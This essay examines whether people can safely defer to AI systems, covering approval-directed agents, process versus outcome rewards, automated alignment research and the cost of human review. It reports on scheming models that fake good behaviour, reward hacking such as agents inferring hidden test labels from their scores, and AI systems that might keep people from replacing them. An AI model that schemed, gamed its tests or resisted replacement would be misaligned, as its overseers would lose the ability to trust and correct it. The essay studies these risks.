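Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* considers letting AI systems do virtually all the work of building and aligning their successors, protecting against other risks and making strategic decisions. It recommends handing over to systems only slightly more capable than the work requires, at roughly the level of top human experts, because more capable ones would be harder to oversee and more likely to be scheming. People could also defer one task at a time, for example by keeping strategic decisions for themselves until later systems proved good enough to make them.

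Developers would test the systems before trusting them. Because the systems would have to do work that nobody can check, part of the testing would have to establish that good behavior on checkable work carries over to the rest. The proposal in *Can we safely automate alignment research* to begin with research that people can evaluate needs the same step. The Redwood Research post gives a personal guess that, given a good start and about a month's lead over rival projects, the chosen systems would have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks. That guess mostly assumes that developers have separately dealt with AIs that deceive their testers, which is the problem that undermines track records most.

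Yudkowsky challenged this kind of plan in the comments on Josh Clymer's *how might we safely pass the buck to ai*. He asked how people who can't tell good arguments about alignment from bad ones could justifiably trust an AI's arguments. In his example, the foundation Open Philanthropy wants an AI to say, in 2020, whether the foundation's forecast of human-level AI in 2050 is groundless. But whenever the foundation holds an essay contest on what it is getting wrong, its judges give the prize to someone who says the risk is even smaller than the foundation thinks. An AI trained on those judgments would learn to be reassuring. *Training AI to do alignment research we don’t already know how to*, a follow-up post, calls this worry "garbage-in, garbage-out".

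Clymer agreed that training an AI to repeat its trainers' current opinions would go badly. He first suggested a chain much like Christiano's bootstrapping, starting with an AI that faithfully simulates Yudkowsky working for three months. Copies of it would create a simulation that could work for six months, and so on up to decades. People couldn't control the later simulations, which would be fully capable of doing something else, but Clymer argued that trust could pass from one to the next. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could build even the first simulation without it becoming dangerous.

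Clymer later said he had meant the chain only as an illustration. His main proposal was to look at how the AI changes its mind. If it isn't deceiving anyone and responds to new evidence as reasonably as the most reasonable people do, he expects that letting it reason for a long time would turn out about as well as letting people do so. Hugh can then approve of how Arthur reasons as well as of its results. He can watch Arthur revise its views on questions he understands and then trust the same habits on questions he doesn't.

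It still requires knowing that Arthur isn't faking those habits. Another commenter pointed out that if developers catch a model scheming and train the behavior away, they usually can't tell whether they removed it or taught the model to hide it. Clymer accepts that preventing such deception is most of the problem people have to solve, and he thinks experiments can make progress on it. His critics think all such plans fail at this step.

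Companies are meanwhile delegating without settling the argument. According to Pistillo and colleagues, AI monitors at Anthropic flag about 100,000 transcripts of AI agents' activity a week, or one or two in every thousand, and people read about 50. Suppose people instead read 50 random transcripts a week for a year and found nothing wrong. Those 2,600 clean cases would put an upper bound of about 0.12% on the failure rate, which would still allow tens of thousands of failures a week among 50 to 100 million transcripts. Reading flagged transcripts is a better use of people's time if the monitors work well, but then the company is deferring to the monitors.

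Pistillo and colleagues write that people at these companies still set the general direction of research and make the most consequential decisions, such as whether to release a model. They expect companies to start delegating those decisions to AI soon, and warn that misalignment could be harder to spot in them than in narrow tasks. A track record for such decisions would also take longer to build, because Hugh can find out in a day whether a program works but may never learn whether a different research priority would have been better.

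Deferring to a surgeon is safer than this partly because the patient can go to someone else. Christiano told Filan that people would struggle to take work back from AI systems because there may be no comparably efficient alternative, and because the systems may by then be able to stop people from switching. He imagines 10 billion humans and 100 billion AI systems of human ability, and compares discovering a problem at that point to learning that one's employees have seized the means of replacing them. Lange's conditions for withdrawing trust are useful only while Hugh can still act on them.

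### What the overseer gives up

When Hugh defers to Arthur, he loses the protection of judging actions in advance. If Arthur recommends a harmful plan that Hugh can't understand, it goes ahead.

Deference also makes Hugh's approval depend on outcomes. Good results lead Hugh to trust Arthur and approve its next recommendation, so Arthur can gain approval by making its results look good. Farquhar and colleagues found that basing approval on outcomes can bring reward hacking back. Suppose engineers test each of Arthur's accelerator parts for a month. A part that runs perfectly for that month but wears out within a year improves Arthur's record more than a part that needs six weeks of adjustment and then lasts for decades.

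Hugh could use the record only to decide whether to trust Arthur, never to train it. Training would then no longer directly reinforce whatever made the results look good. But if the developers discard every version of Arthur with a disappointing record and train another, they are still selecting for good-looking results, though more slowly.

Hugh can also limit deference to decisions where mistakes show up quickly and do little damage, and insist on understanding the rest. He gives up little by doing this for accelerator parts. But the 30-year energy plan has no comparable track record behind it, and he can't judge it on its merits, so he still has to choose between approving and refusing it.

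## Does the limit make approval-directed systems uncompetitive?

An overseer who refuses every plan he can't judge will sometimes refuse one that would have worked, and a less cautious rival may carry it out. The capability a developer gives up by choosing a safer design is called the design's competitiveness cost, or alignment tax. If the loss is large enough, developers may never use the design, however safe it is.

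### Inventing with ideas the overseer doesn't have

Abram Demski raised this problem for approval-directed agents in 2018, and Byrnes develops it in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*. Byrnes thinks AI systems doing enough work to matter would probably have to evaluate billions or trillions of plans. Real people couldn't judge them all, so a learned imitation of Hugh would have to do it inside Arthur's planning, and the imitation would have no more knowledge than Hugh.

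In Byrnes's nanotechnology example, Arthur's imitation of Hugh can't usefully judge an idea like "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances". A rival trained on outcomes can instead try the idea, measure the resulting material, and do more of whatever worked. It can then build further concepts on this one, while Arthur is limited to the concepts Hugh already has.

How much Arthur loses depends on which ideas Hugh can't follow. Suppose Arthur and the rival can each test 1,000 ideas, whose quality has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, like the drafts in the section on search. The rival's best idea has an expected quality of 3.24. If Hugh understands only one idea in ten, Arthur chooses from 100 ideas and his best averages 2.51, a modest loss. But people may already have used up the best of the easily understood ideas. If the ideas Hugh can follow are one unit worse on average, Arthur's best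 falls to 1.51, while the rival's stays at about 3.2.

The critics also need to explain why a weaker product would lead developers to abandon the design. On this account, customers move to the more capable system, its developer earns more and can train a better successor, and the cautious developer has to drop the restriction or lose its influence. A commenter under Byrnes's post argues that no rival design is needed, because if developers make an AI safer by limiting its intelligence, someone will copy the design and remove the limit.

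### Replies to the critics

Christiano has written that he doesn't see why an approval-directed agent would be at a serious disadvantage compared with one trained by reinforcement learning, though he does see why a system that only imitates people would be. In his view, developers would ideally collect what they need from the overseer in advance. If they can't, he thinks they can tolerate an oversight overhead of less than 1%, and that this is enough.

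If rating an action costs ten times as much as taking it, the overhead stays below 1% as long as the overseer rates fewer than one action in 1,000. If an action costs Arthur a cent and a careful rating takes $50 of Hugh's time, Hugh can rate only one action in 500,000 at 1% overhead. Arthur has to predict the ratings for the rest, which is feasible if his actions resemble one another and much harder if each is new.

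Reducing the effort of oversight also doesn't give Hugh the knowledge he lacks. Christiano himself describes a difficult case in which an action reliably has good results but it is hard to find out why. Arthur may have learned from millions of training examples that certain steps work. Hugh could approve of them because they have worked before, but he would then be judging by results and lose some of the protection that foresight gives him.

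Another commenter under Byrnes's post suggests rewarding the AI for explanations that the simulated human understands well enough to rerun the experiments. Arthur didn't start out with the concept of plasma flux resonances either. Hugh should reject the plan if the concept is nonsense. Otherwise, Arthur built it from other concepts, which may be easier for Hugh to grasp.

This is a good reply when the chain of concepts is short. But if the idea rests on 20 others that each take a physicist a week to learn, Arthur would have to predict what Hugh would think after 20 weeks of study, and the real Hugh couldn't easily supply examples for Arthur to learn from. The rival could spend those weeks running experiments.

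In the comments on the post by Farquhar and colleagues, a reader asked why companies hadn't already adopted MONA if it was such a good way to train an agent that uses a computer. Rohin Shah, one of MONA's designers, declined to speculate about companies' reasons, but he doubted that any AI laboratory, even one that cared only about capabilities, was so competent that he couldn't suggest improvements.

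He also thought companies probably didn't want to use MONA yet, because he saw too little serious reward hacking at the time to justify the lost reward. This may already be changing. In Anthropic's 2026 experiment with automated researchers, described earlier, some agents worked out hidden test labels from their scores. Stronger agents will probably find more such tricks, which lower the real value of the reward that MONA gives up.

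Shah thought an agent trained this way would still be of some use in the meantime. Suppose an inattentive overseer approves of clicking "Menu" when the agent should be booking a table. The overseer can see what has happened so far, so next he should approve of going back and then of clicking "Book". The agent wastes some clicks but gets the table. Shah took no position on how it would compare with an agent trained on outcomes.

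Farquhar hopes a coalition will form behind designs that are good enough rather than as powerful as possible. He thinks people might support this if they felt confident they could still have the nice things they want, but he calls the hope a gamble.

### Rewarding steps or rewarding answers

Research on mathematical reasoning offers a partial test, because developers can reward either a model's steps or its final answer. Approving steps is closer to what Hugh does, but Shah points out that developers can rate every step and still let later rewards influence earlier steps, which MONA forbids.

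*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022), a DeepMind study, compared models trained on complete human solutions to school math problems with models trained only on whether their final answers were right. The researchers counted wrong answers and, among the right answers, how often people found a mistake in the reasoning.

| Training | How the final solution was chosen from 96 | Wrong answers | Right answers with faulty reasoning |
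|---|---|---|---|
| Human solutions | Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers only | Most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Final answers only | Reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Reward model's scores | Reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% |

Training on final answers gave almost the same accuracy for far less human work, because each label was a few characters long instead of a full solution. The reasoning was worse, though the raters disagreed enough to make the size of the difference uncertain. One model correctly calculated that a man uses 12 face masks in two days, but its solution included the statement "there are 2 days in a day".

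The reward model in the table was trained only on whether final answers were right. It still agreed with human judgments of the steps 85% of the time, compared with 77% for the labels it was trained on. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing a correct step was easier for the model than working out the answer. They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where bad reasoning usually leads to a wrong answer.

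*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), an OpenAI study, used harder problems and found a clearer advantage for step feedback. People labeled 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions, and a reward model learned to estimate the probability that each step was correct. A solution's score was the product of these probabilities, so one doubtful step could give the whole solution a low score. A ten-step solution scores 0.82 if every step has a probability of 0.98, but only 0.27 if nine steps have a probability of 0.99 and one has 0.3.

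The researchers then had different reward models choose among many solutions from the same generator. On recent science and mathematics exams, the model trained on steps chose a correct solution 72.9% of the time, and the one trained on final answers did so 63.8% of the time. Its lead on the main test grew with the number of solutions. However, Lightman and colleagues used the reward models only to choose among finished solutions. They deliberately didn't train the generator against them, which tends to exploit a reward model's mistakes more.

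In late 2024, OpenAI's o1 drew attention to reasoning models, which work through long chains of thought before answering. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek built a comparable model. DeepSeek trained an early version, R1-Zero, with rewards from simple rules that checked whether the answer and format were correct. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project from the company's papers, the developers avoided a learned reward model because they found that large-scale training might teach a model to exploit it.

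They had also tried rewarding individual steps but gave up early on. They found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to tell whether an intermediate step was right. They also concluded that a model trained on such rewards would inevitably learn to exploit the grader, so they would have to keep retraining the grader.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds that training on outcomes lets a model learn to notice and correct its own mistakes partway through, which step-by-step rewards might prevent. Hugh could easily cause this problem by marking down every false start, because Arthur would then learn not to try anything that might turn out to be one.

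DeepSeek's experience supports the critics in mathematics and programming, where software can check the answer. It is weaker evidence about approval in general, because the step grader was a learned model, not a person who had thought about each step for hours. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that models that grade steps can be gamed just like those that grade results, and proposes replacing them with programmed checks of each step. An AI agent's individual actions in the world often have no clear right answer, so developers estimate their value from the eventual outcome, which turns a reward for steps into a reward for outcomes spread over the steps.

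### When nobody can score the result

Even DeepSeek's R1, a model known for learning without human preferences, wasn't trained on outcomes alone. R1-Zero wrote poorly readable text and mixed languages, so for R1 DeepSeek added thousands of examples of more natural reasoning and a reward for keeping to one language. The reward slightly lowered performance, but people found the result easier to read. A later stage brought human preferences into training by using a reward model to make R1 more helpful and less harmful.

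*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* makes a similar distinction. Outcome rewards work well when developers can verify a task's answer, but may not be enough for subjective tasks such as creative writing. For those tasks, developers still collect human preferences or have a model grade the output against a rubric (a list of criteria). The AI audiologist discussed earlier, for example, is built around a rubric.

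Open-ended mathematical proofs also lack a final answer to check. *LeanPRM* (2026) describes a way to train a grader for such proofs, using step labels from the proof checker Lean instead of from people. The trained grader then reads proofs written in ordinary prose. So step feedback has remained useful where final answers can't be checked.

The competitive argument is considerably weaker for tasks whose outcomes nobody has measured, because a developer can't gain an advantage by training on those outcomes. If Hugh can't tell a good 30-year energy plan from a bad one, a rival's raters probably can't either, and neither company can wait 30 years for the result. The rival can train on something measurable instead, such as whether officials adopt the plan, but then it is training an AI to persuade officials.

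### What human review costs

Approval also takes people's time. The best recent evidence comes from software companies, where developers submit changes as pull requests and colleagues normally review them before adding them to the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double completed pull requests per engineer.

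The company reached the goal after ten months. Total pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times.

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| A human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |

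By these figures, the number of pull requests that no person reviewed grew roughly ninefold, because 32% of the larger total is about nine times 11% of the smaller one. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while silent approvals per reviewer roughly doubled. So reviewers did about as many careful reviews as before and handled the extra work by approving more pull requests without comment.

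The company's quality measures didn't get worse. It reversed a slightly smaller share of changes than before, and developers weren't more likely to fix bugs after AI-written changes than to add features. He and colleagues read this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but their measures would miss many defects, outages and code that is hard to maintain. The company was also unusually enthusiastic about AI and didn't limit spending on the tools, so it may not be typical.

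Public projects show a similar shift. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found that most AI-generated pull requests on the code-sharing site GitHub get no review. AI agents do much of the reviewing that remains. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations that found people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code. At their own company, He and colleagues found no extra rounds, but AI-written changes took about 20% longer to go from first human review to completion.

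*Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that some open-source projects have responded with rules that allow AI help but require contributors to disclose it and a person to take responsibility. Adding AI reviewers may not solve the problem. Interviews in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) suggest that developers adopt AI review because they have too much to review, but the survey results don't support the idea that AI review removes the difficulty.

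Outcome-trained systems need review too, so a rival saves time only if it skips the review. Arthur should need less review, but only if it learns from careful reviews. If developers trained it on the silent approvals at this company, it would learn what gets past a busy colleague. Competition could therefore weaken an approval-directed system, even if no one abandons the design, by leading overseers to spend less time on each rating.

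### How the cost varies by task

The limit hurts competitiveness most when success can be measured reliably but the overseer can't make sense of the steps that lead to it. Uesato and colleagues give the example of laying out a computer chip. Developers can train a system on measured results such as chip area and power consumption, but rating the steps requires detailed knowledge of chip design. Byrnes's nanotechnology case is similar if the desired property is easy to measure and testing is safe.

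Hugh can recover much of this loss while still directing Arthur by approval. He could approve of Arthur simulating a million chip layouts and keeping the one that uses the least power, as he can approve of any theorem that Lean accepts. He needs to understand the measure, the limits on the search and the damage a bad candidate could do, but not the winning layout. Arthur falls behind mainly on long projects in which Hugh insists on understanding each decision, or in which the final measure is too easy to fake.

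The limit is probably a small disadvantage for advice, essays and long-term plans, where competitors also depend on human judgment. A company might gain an advantage by having better overseers. If one developer's raters spend three hours on each plan and use good critics, while another's click a thumbs-up after ten seconds, the first developer's agent has a better standard to learn from. The slower ratings cost more, though, and customers may not notice the difference.

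Outcome-trained systems can also do worse by the user's real standard. Suppose an outcome-trained coding agent passes the available tests on 90 tasks out of 100, but 15 of those programs work only on the tests. An approval-directed agent passes on 80 tasks, and two of those programs work only on the tests. The approval-directed agent has completed more tasks, 78 to 75, but a customer who compares test scores will choose the outcome-trained one. Farquhar and colleagues found a similar result on a small scale, where their ordinary agent earned the higher reward but wrote worse programs.

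They note that developers may be able to spot such a reversal with a high-quality evaluation that they haven't used in training. Large customers can commission one, but someone choosing a chatbot for personal advice usually can't, and might well prefer the one that agrees with him.

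## Is work that people can evaluate enough for what they want from advanced AI?

An approval-directed agent could do worse than a rival on some tasks and still deliver most of what people hope to get from advanced AI. If Arthur can't make better decisions than Hugh can judge, how much that limit matters depends on how many of the hoped-for benefits people can judge and how long judging them takes.

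### Sorting the benefits

People can judge some work almost at once, such as a program they can run or a formal proof a computer can check. They judge a drug, a battery material or an engine by trying it, which can take years. They can hardly judge other work before they have to act on it, such as a philosophical theory, a 30-year energy plan, or an argument that the next AI system will be safe.

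Carlsmith divides research in a similar way in *Can we safely automate alignment research*. In "number-go-up" fields, researchers try to improve a clear measurement. In "normal science", experiments or formal methods constrain what they can claim. In "conceptual research", they can only think and argue about a question. Carlsmith sorts work by how people evaluate it, not by the kind of thinking involved. Einstein's theory of relativity was a huge conceptual advance, but it doesn't count as conceptual research because physicists could test its predictions.

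| How people judge the work | Examples | What an approval-directed agent can offer |
|---|---|---|
| Quickly, by inspection or an automatic check | Much software, formal proofs | Work far beyond what its overseer could produce |
| Slowly, by trial | Drugs, materials, engineering | The same, but only as fast as the tests allow |
| Hardly at all before it matters | Philosophy, long-term strategy, parts of safety research | More work, done faster, at roughly the overseer's standard |

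A single project can include all three. Hugh can have someone check the arithmetic in the energy plan this afternoon. Engineers can spend two years finding out whether the proposed batteries wear out. But whether a neighboring country will still be selling gas in 2050 is a matter of opinion, so Arthur's forecast is only as useful as Hugh's ability to tell a good forecast from a bad one. Even if Hugh can't judge the forecast, better batteries would still improve the plan a great deal.

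### Using a drug that nobody understands

Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, and pharmacologists didn't work out how it relieves pain until the 1970s. People could rely on it in the meantime because they could see that it worked.

Suppose Arthur proposes a new drug and Hugh can't follow the chemistry. Doctors randomly assign 500 patients to the drug and 500 to a placebo, so the two groups should otherwise be alike. If 60% of the first group and 50% of the second recover, the drug probably works, because a useless drug would do that well in fewer than 1 in 1,000 such trials.

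Hugh doesn't have to understand the drug's mechanism or trust Arthur. He only needs to be able to judge whether the trial was fair. When he deferred to Arthur about accelerator parts, he accepted a new design because earlier ones had worked. Here he tests the new drug itself, so a drug that doesn't work will fail the trial, whatever Arthur's reason for proposing it.

But a trial shows only what happens during the trial. If the drug kills one patient in 10,000, there is only a 5% chance that anyone in a group of 500 will die of it. A one-year trial can't reveal damage that takes 20 years to appear. And if Arthur searches thousands of compounds for the one most likely to pass, the one he picks may cause the kind of harm that the trial misses.

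Trials can also be too slow. If each takes five years and each new drug builds on the last, ten rounds of improvement take 50 years, however fast Arthur thinks. Arthur can still help by choosing better candidates. If a company can run 20 trials at a time and Arthur raises the share that succeed from 10% to 30%, the company gets six new drugs from each batch instead of two. Carlsmith points out a related problem with business strategies. Profits eventually show whether a strategy worked, but these results are so slow and so few that it is hard to train an AI on them.

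Sometimes the test itself is too dangerous. The risk in a drug trial falls on volunteers, and doctors can stop if too many fall ill. Releasing a possibly hostile AI to test it could endanger everyone, which would leave no control group, and people might not be able to stop it.

### Do gifted people avoid work that is hard to judge?

People may already avoid some kinds of work because the results are hard to judge. In the comments on Byrnes's *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, a reader asked whether this is why people like John von Neumann and Terence Tao choose mathematics, where checking an answer is easier than finding one, over philosophy or long-term strategy. The reader thought von Neumann did surprisingly little philosophy and strategy for someone with his abilities and interests.

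Byrnes replied that this had little to do with his post, but he partly agreed. He thinks smart people tend to enjoy fields that reward merit, and fields tend to do so when quality is easy to judge. He doubts this is the whole explanation. Von Neumann and Tao presumably got good at mathematics by thinking about it all the time, probably because they enjoyed it. Byrnes has a child who, at about eight, would interrupt a dinner conversation about politics to share a discovery about perfect squares.

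The reader argued that if human thinkers face the same limit as approval-directed AI, their example can't prove that the limit can be overcome. But a method that overcame it for AI might also help the most gifted people do more in philosophy and strategy.

Two famous mathematicians are weak evidence for such a drift, though, because it is easy to tell who is brilliant in a field where quality is easy to judge. There may be philosophers as gifted as von Neumann whom nobody has recognized.

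Another commenter disputed that long-term strategy is hard to judge, arguing that people either achieve their goals or don't. The commenter suggested testing strategies in advance with something like the tabletop exercise based on the AI 2027 scenario, in which players act out how AI development might go. Such a game could expose a plan that fails as soon as a rival responds sensibly. But it tests the plan only against responses the players think of, so it is hardly an independent check on their judgment.

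### Outsourcing alignment research

People disagree most about whether evaluable work is enough when the work is alignment research, because the safety of more capable systems may depend on that research. In 2022, Leike proposed building AI systems to do alignment research that people would evaluate. Carlsmith, following Leike, calls an AI that can safely do this research as well as the best human experts an "alignment MVP", for minimum viable product. It would do top researchers' work much faster and in much larger amounts, without needing to exceed human judgment. Carlsmith argues that building one is no harder than building a safe superintelligence directly.

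He also distinguishes two ways of evaluating research. Hugh can judge a string theory textbook by reading it, or by asking who wrote it and who reviewed it. People usually do both. When a colleague hands Hugh a paper, he checks the argument, but he also has good reason to think the colleague was trying to get it right. He may not have that reason with an AI, in which case he learns less from the same amount of reading.

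In *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023), Wentworth thinks the main obstacle is the customer. He starts with a comedy sketch in which a client wants seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some of them in green ink. An expert tries to explain why nobody can draw them, and the client concludes that the job is possible in principle.

Wentworth gives the example of someone who asks a language model whether people will be happy with the results of an action it has just proposed. The model only predicts what text would usually follow such a question, so its answer has nothing to do with whether the action will turn out well. The person's boss trusts the answer anyway, because a colleague has examined the model's internals and correctly reported that it isn't trying to deceive anyone. Wentworth expects at least 30% of the people who want to outsource alignment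 to find this mistake obvious, but he thinks real mistakes will be subtler.

He adds that choosing an expert takes some expertise too. Developers also can't fix the problem by trying again, because a client who doesn't notice a failure has no reason to try again.

He proposes that people learn more about alignment themselves, and he expects even partial knowledge to help. Suppose one in ten of Arthur's proposals is sound, and Hugh accepts 90% of the sound ones. If Hugh accepts half of the unsound ones, only 17% of the proposals he accepts are sound. That share rises to 33% if he learns enough to accept only 20% of the unsound ones, and to 67% if he accepts only 5% of them.

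A review published with the post replies that understanding an idea is easier than inventing it. If people couldn't recognize good ideas, someone who solved alignment would be no better at convincing others than someone with a wrong solution. Leike similarly argues that people who can't evaluate an AI's proposals can't evaluate one another's either.

This is a good reason to expect people to recognize a sound solution, but they could still accept an unsound one. The reviewer also worries that a reckless company would consult its AI and carry out the reckless plan it suggested. The reviewer sees some hope in outsourcing if people move one step at a time, think hard about each proposal and have strong safeguards against deception, which nobody yet knows how to build.

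### What automated researchers could do in 2026

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports some of the best evidence for Leike's plan. Teams of five agents, all running Claude Opus 4.8, looked for ways to train small open models out of ten kinds of bad behavior, including sycophancy, deception and making up facts. For up to 48 hours, the agents proposed a method, trained a model for about 30 minutes, saw its score and tried again.

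For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}$$

A model that went from 0.4 to 0.7 would have closed half the gap to 1.0. The agents maximized the geometric mean over three to five benchmarks, which rewards methods that improve all of them. Scores of 0.8 and 0.2 on two benchmarks give a geometric mean of 0.4, and a method that fails to improve one of its benchmarks scores zero overall.

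The top-scoring method for each behavior also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. When the agents optimized only one benchmark, the improvement didn't generalize.

The researchers also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety, covering seven of the ten behaviors. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Giving the agents a human idea to start from made no difference.

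In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65% on simulated conversations that test for all ten behaviors. The released model, which had been through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. This resembles one round of Christiano's bootstrapping, with a successor only slightly more capable than its overseer.

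People chose what to measure, and the measurements missed things. The researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged a model's general abilities. Yet all ten winning methods lowered the models' scores for following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. The check missed these drops because it used so few test questions that it could reliably catch only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. The agents also have nothing to optimize when a failure is new or rare and nobody has written a benchmark for it. Another version of the paper has a title that fits the evidence better, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*.

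Agents did much worse on open questions. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days, $3,000 of model use and access to computing power to answer each one. The researchers who wrote those papers then graded the results as if reviewing them for a conference.

The agents, which also ran on Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and then presented weak negative results as real findings. They gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours and spent less than half their budget. They had AI reviewers read drafts dozens of times, and the reviews never recommended acceptance. The reviews identified many of the problems the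 authors later raised, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. A second run on one of the questions, with GPT‑5.6 Sol, failed in similar ways.

There were only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. Even so, the result is better evidence of what current agents can do than of the limit human judgment places on AI, because the graders easily saw that the work was bad. But they had spent months on the same question, and a company with thousands of such projects couldn't find a grader with that much experience for each one.

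OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a stage in between. In September, the company announced that, by its own measurements, it had an automated "research intern" that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its research staff now use about three working days of agent time for every working day of their own. But over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and planning still makes up a very small share of what the agents do. People set the priorities and decide which results to pursue.

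In 2026, AI systems did best on work that people could score, and people still mostly decided what was worth doing. That division of labor suits an approval-directed agent well. It would no longer be enough if alignment came to depend on questions that neither people nor benchmarks could settle.

### Mistakes that survive review

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that what people want from advanced AI does depend on questions they can't easily evaluate. The paper assumes that the AIs doing safety research aren't trying to sabotage anything. These AIs help produce an overall safety assessment, which estimates the chance that the next system is secretly pursuing its own goals. Human researchers can check the code and statistics behind each experiment. It is much harder to judge what an experiment on a small model implies about a much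 more capable one, and people may consistently get this wrong.

Science often recovers from such mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light traveled through a substance called the luminiferous aether. They gave up the idea after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's work in 1905. Being wrong about the aether for decades did little harm. But if a safety assessment is too optimistic, a company may release a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake.

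Combining results is also difficult. Suppose Hugh thinks there is a 50% chance that the next system is scheming. Arthur then produces ten papers, each reporting a result that is twice as likely if the system is honest. If the papers are independent, the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1%. If all ten rely on one shared assumption and together provide no more evidence than one paper, the chance falls only to about 33%. Hugh could check every paper, find no mistakes, and still underestimate the chance of scheming by a factor of more than 300 because he treated the papers as independent.

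Human research has this problem too, but the paper predicts it will be worse in research done by AI, partly because copies of one model share blind spots and partly because training on human approval doesn't remove the mistakes that reviewers miss. Some of these may be mistakes no person would make, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model that researchers are testing it.

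### Enough, enough for a transition, or not enough

There is a strong case that work people can evaluate is enough for software, drugs and materials. Someone who mainly wants cures for diseases can accept the limit set by the overseer's judgment and wait for clinical trials. The disagreement is mostly about whether people can get those benefits safely, which involves the work that is hardest to judge.

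Leike thinks work that people can evaluate is enough for solving alignment too. In his view, people don't have to come up with the new ideas themselves if they can recognize them with help from AI they trust. Chen and colleagues' results fit this view, but cover only failures that somebody already knew how to measure.

Christiano has a more modest aim. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, from 2019, he says he hopes his research will help future AI systems align the next ones, and leave those systems in roughly as good a position as people are in now. He thinks it would be enough to build something slightly smarter than people that would help them build something slightly smarter still. He reports that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky works, expect alignment to fail gradually over such a series. Christiano thinks ever smarter minds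 might prevent this, but says it is very hard to know.

Carlsmith also plans for a transition. He is cautiously optimistic that people can build an alignment MVP mostly through experiments, without major advances that they could judge only by argument. The automated researchers could then run huge numbers of experiments on ways to judge conceptual work. For example, they could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and see which kinds of assistance help people find them. On this view, Hugh's judgment only has to be good enough for the first step, as long as that step improves it.

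Wentworth and the AI Security Institute's researchers think work that people can evaluate won't be enough by itself. Wentworth wants people to become better customers before they outsource the hard parts. The institute's researchers conclude that AI systems will have to do hard-to-judge research reliably the first time, and that neither training on easier tasks nor current methods of assisted oversight can yet ensure this. Debate, for instance, can break a safety assessment into smaller claims, but nobody has a good way to combine those claims when they are uncertain and overlap.

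Experiments could narrow the disagreement between these last two positions. Carlsmith suggests keeping recent results in string theory out of an AI's training data, then seeing whether physicists from other fields can use the AI to reproduce them. If they succeed, that would show that people can sometimes get expert work from an AI in fields where they aren't experts. String theorists could confirm the answer, but nobody could confirm a safety assessment of the first system more capable than any person in the same way.
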